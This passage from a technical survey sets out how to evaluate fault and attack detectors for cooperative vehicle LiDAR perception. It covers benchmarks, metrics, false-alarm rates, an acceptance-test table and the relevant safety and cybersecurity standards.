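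For Adv-MCity, the same researchers fitted three cars with 32-beam LiDARs, precise positioning units and C-V2X radios. They recorded the network traffic as well as the scans, so a replay includes real transmission delays. Adv-MCity has only eight scenarios, so a system that passed all of them could still have a failure rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence.

Honest scans disagree more in V2X-Real than in simulation. One way to measure how this affects a check is the probability that the check gives an attacked case a higher suspicion score than a clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Zhang, Zhang and Mao measured a probability of 0.70 to 0.82 for CAD on the simulated OPV2V dataset and 0.66 on V2X-Real.

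Zhang, Jin and colleagues released code that reruns their main OPV2V attacks and CAD's response to them in about a day on a modest graphics card. The release leaves out the tests with delay, pose error and a second attacker, the recordings from real cars, and the comparisons with other defences. An evaluator would have to rebuild these parts, which include several of the most important tests for a road system.

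### Benchmarks with damaged sensors

Newer benchmarks add sensor damage and bad weather. *DSRC* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) corrupted the LiDAR scans in OPV2V and DAIR-V2X in six ways: missing beams, motion blur, fog, snow, interference between LiDARs, and a change of sensor type. The table gives average precision on DAIR-V2X at 70% overlap. F-Cooper is an older method that keeps the largest feature value any vehicle reports for each location. DSRC is the paper's own method.

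| Method | Clean | Missing beams | Fog | Snow | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 42.4 | 33.6 | 19.8 | 26.8 | 35.1 |
| Late fusion | 43.5 | 30.4 | 25.1 | 28.0 | 33.8 |
| F-Cooper | 41.7 | 27.8 | 18.6 | 11.7 | 34.0 |
| DSRC | 56.5 | 42.6 | 33.7 | 33.5 | 51.3 |

Snow reduced accuracy by 72% for F-Cooper and by 37% for a vehicle on its own. Sharing can therefore make a bad scan more harmful, probably because F-Cooper's fusion rule lets one vehicle's noise override another's good data.

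These scores measure how well a system finds objects, but not whether it detects a failed sensor. An evaluator could test this by reusing the corrupted scans, with only one vehicle's scan corrupted at a time so that the check has a sound scan to compare it with. The toolkit of 27 LiDAR faults described earlier could supply more kinds of corruption. *RCP-Bench* (Du, Qu and colleagues, 2025) has 14 kinds of corruption in six cooperative settings, but only for cameras.

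The system should be tested separately in bad weather. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) points out that OPV2V lacks realistic weather and that Adver-City, a cooperative dataset that includes bad weather, does not model how the weather affects LiDAR. The paper adds versions of both datasets with physics-based simulations of weather damage.

*Understanding and Repairing Cooperative Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) also uses scans from natural bad weather, including heavy snow. It reports that detectors can miss a vehicle because weather has changed the returns from its surroundings. In simulated weather, restoring returns near missed vehicles allowed detectors to find more of those vehicles than restoring other returns from outside the vehicles. A weather test should therefore record separately whether the scan contains an obstacle's points and whether the detector drew a box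 around them.

### Four things to measure

Average precision alone reveals little about faults. Counts of the false objects that fusion adds or fails to remove are more informative. Guo and colleagues compared early and late fusion of LiDAR data on OPV2V, and both had an average precision of 0.96. Late fusion added an average of 1.1 false objects per frame that the ego vehicle had not reported on its own, while early fusion added none. Both methods also failed to remove an average of 1.2 false objects per frame that the ego vehicle had reported.

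An evaluator should measure detection, naming, blame and driving separately, because a system can succeed at one and fail at the others. In the earlier example of a neighbour's LiDAR turned by 2 degrees, the 2023 decision tree by Zhang, Li and colleagues would produce these results:

| Measure | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Detection per frame | The tree reports a fault | Correct |
| Name of the fault | "Phantom obstacle" instead of a turned sensor | Wrong |
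| Blame | The ego vehicle's scan instead of the neighbour's | Wrong |
| Effect on driving | The vehicle stops avoiding a real pedestrian | Dangerous |

A test that counted only detections would record this as a success.

Detection rates also depend on the alarm threshold. Zhang and Mao (2024), in *Stealthy Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, put CAD's threshold at about 0.8 square metres of conflicting ground, well below the 2.7 given earlier. A car 4 metres long would reach the lower threshold after a sideways shift of 0.2 metres. CAD's published rates use the thresholds that gave the best results on the test cases, which tends to overstate a method's performance. An evaluator should set the thresholds on one group of recordings, then measure all four results on another group with the same thresholds.

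The test set should include ordinary faults as well as attacks, and the results should show how often the system confuses each type of fault with each of the others. The results should also give the share of faulty vehicles that the system identifies and the share of sound vehicles that it wrongly flags as faulty. The fault should be in the ego vehicle in some runs and in a neighbour in others, since several designs treat one or the other as reliable by default.

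For driving, Guo and colleagues use the CARLA driving score:

score = R × P

The score is R × P, where R is the share of the route that the vehicle completes and P starts at 1 and shrinks by a set factor with each infraction. If a collision has a factor of 0.6, a vehicle that completes 80% of the route and has one collision scores 0.48. Needless braking lowers the score only if it causes an infraction or stops the vehicle from finishing. A test of a fault check should therefore also count hard stops on a clear road and record the shortest time to collision.

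### Why per-frame rates mislead

Suppose a check wrongly raises an alarm in 3% of fault-free frames and runs ten times a second. The average time between false alarms is

1 / (0.03 × 10) = 3.3 seconds

No one could use a vehicle that braked at every alarm. A common remedy is to wait for three alarms in a row. If each frame has an independent probability p of an alarm, the average number of frames until the first run of three is

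(1 − p³) / (p³ · (1 − p))

For p = 0.03 this is about 38,200 frames, or 64 minutes. The third alarm comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 15 m/s travels 3 metres in that time.

The same rule delays true alarms by more than 0.2 seconds if the check misses the fault in some frames. A check that detects a fault in 84% of frames takes 4.3 frames on average to raise three alarms in a row. One that detects it in half the frames, roughly PoseGuard's rate on real driving sequences, takes 14. By then the fault has lasted 1.3 seconds, and the car has travelled almost 20 metres.

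The 64-minute figure also depends on the errors being independent, and they usually aren't. A pose error or a difference in viewpoint can last for seconds and cause the same false alarm in frame after frame. Suppose the overall rate is still 3%, but each false alarm has an 80% chance of continuing into the next frame. A new burst of alarms starts every 167 frames on average, and 64% of bursts last for at least three frames, so the vehicle would get three false alarms in a row every 26 seconds on average.

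Published results show this kind of clustering. More than 80% of CAD's false alarms were over 60 metres from any honest vehicle, and an object at that distance usually stays far away for many frames. In one Adv-MCity scenario, an attack hid a moving car for 45 frames, then failed for the last five because the car had moved farther from the attacker. If the frames were independent, the chance that all five failures would come at the end would be about one in two million.

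A more useful measure is the number of separate alarm episodes per hour of continuous, fault-free driving, with nearby and distant alarms counted separately. If a test of T hours produces no false alarms, the true rate is below about 3/T per hour with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one an hour takes at least three hours of driving without a false alarm. At ten frames a second, all of OPV2V lasts 19 minutes, so even a test with no false alarms could only show that the rate is below about nine an hour. One an hour may still be too many, since 1,000 cars each driving an hour a day would produce about 1,000 false alarms daily.

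### An acceptance list

The tests below target the main weaknesses of published fault checks. The last three columns show how far three of the systems have been tested by their developers.

| Test | The system passes if | 2023 system | CAD | PoseGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed object, with and without false points | The vehicle keeps avoiding the object | With false points only | False data from a neighbour only | No, shifted objects only |
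| Blind neighbour | It does not call a real obstacle a phantom | No | Ordinary blocked views, no dead sensor | No separate test |
| Wrong pose | It keeps real obstacles and suspects the pose | No | Errors up to 0.2 m and 0.2° | No separate test |
| Stale data | It corrects for the delay or discards the data | No | 100 ms delay | No separate test |
| Two faults at once | It keeps every obstacle that a sound view shows | No | Two dishonest vehicles | Up to three attackers, but no detection rate |
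| Few neighbours | It treats unconfirmed ground as unsafe | One neighbour | Ego vehicle's map alone | Attacker as the only neighbour |
| Closed-loop driving with braking limits | It avoids collisions and needless hard stops | One run, no fault and no realistic braking limit | Alarms on recordings only | 22 runs, alarms only |

CAD has undergone the widest range of these tests. Adding a second attacker lowered its true-positive rate by only about 5 percentage points. But the pose errors and delays in its tests were mild compared with those in the V2X-Seq recordings and C-V2X measurements described earlier.

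Studies of detection accuracy use longer delays. Han and colleagues and *CoST* (2025) both tested delays of up to 500 milliseconds. *CoST* varied delay on one dataset and pose error on another, so its results do not show the combined effect. An acceptance test should include both at once, because correcting one can make the other worse. Yang and colleagues' packet-loss tests on DAIR-V2X and V2X-Real can serve as a template for testing what happens when a neighbour drops out.

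Tests of other systems fill some of the gaps. Geissler and colleagues simulated a LiDAR with a blind sector, and Redmill and Srinivasan tested a vehicle with a wrong pose. None of the systems covered here has a published test against the most demanding combination, a roadside spoofer working with a car that shares false data.

Guo and colleagues tested cooperative perception in closed-loop driving. They began with 32 CARLA routes and dropped any on which the vehicle committed a violation even with perfect perception, so that they could attribute violations on the remaining routes to the cooperative perception system. They added delays of 500 to 1,000 milliseconds and pose errors of up to 0.6 metres and 0.6 degrees. They concluded that cooperative systems cope poorly with such interference while driving, and that more perception errors may lead to more violations.

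Their set-up would need two changes to test a fault check. It places a new roadside unit 12 metres ahead of the vehicle every five seconds, so the vehicle always has a neighbour. Some runs should leave these units out. Each route should also be run with and without the fault, and with the check on and off. The fault-free runs show how false alarms affect driving, and the runs with the fault show whether the check prevents collisions. The simulated car must have realistic brakes and delays, or it will escape from situations that a real car could not.

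### What safety and cybersecurity rules require

Vehicle standards divide these hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a dead LiDAR sector. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a mirror image or a detector that misses cars in snow. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks. A fault check falls under all three standards, because a pedestrian can disappear from a scan for any of these reasons.

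ISO 21448 requires developers to identify the conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour, set acceptance criteria, and show that the remaining risk meets them. ISO/SAE 21434 requires them to identify possible attacks, assess how feasible and harmful each would be, and decide how to treat the risk. Its scope includes a vehicle's interfaces, so that analysis should cover data from neighbouring vehicles. The standard does not prescribe a particular defence.

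UN Regulation 155 is legally binding in the countries that apply it. It requires manufacturers to have an approved system for managing cybersecurity and to show that they have assessed the risks to each type of vehicle, put protections in place and tested them. The regulation lists malicious messages from other vehicles or roadside units as a threat, and the protection it lists is verifying that messages are authentic and unaltered.

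Digital signatures meet that requirement, but a dishonest participant can sign fabricated points. The regulation also requires the manufacturer to use another suitable protection if a listed one is not sufficient for a risk. A manufacturer that identifies fabricated point clouds as a risk would therefore need more than signatures, and comparing scans is one option. The regulation sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-alarm rate for such a check, so the manufacturer would have to choose its own limits and justify them to the approval authority.
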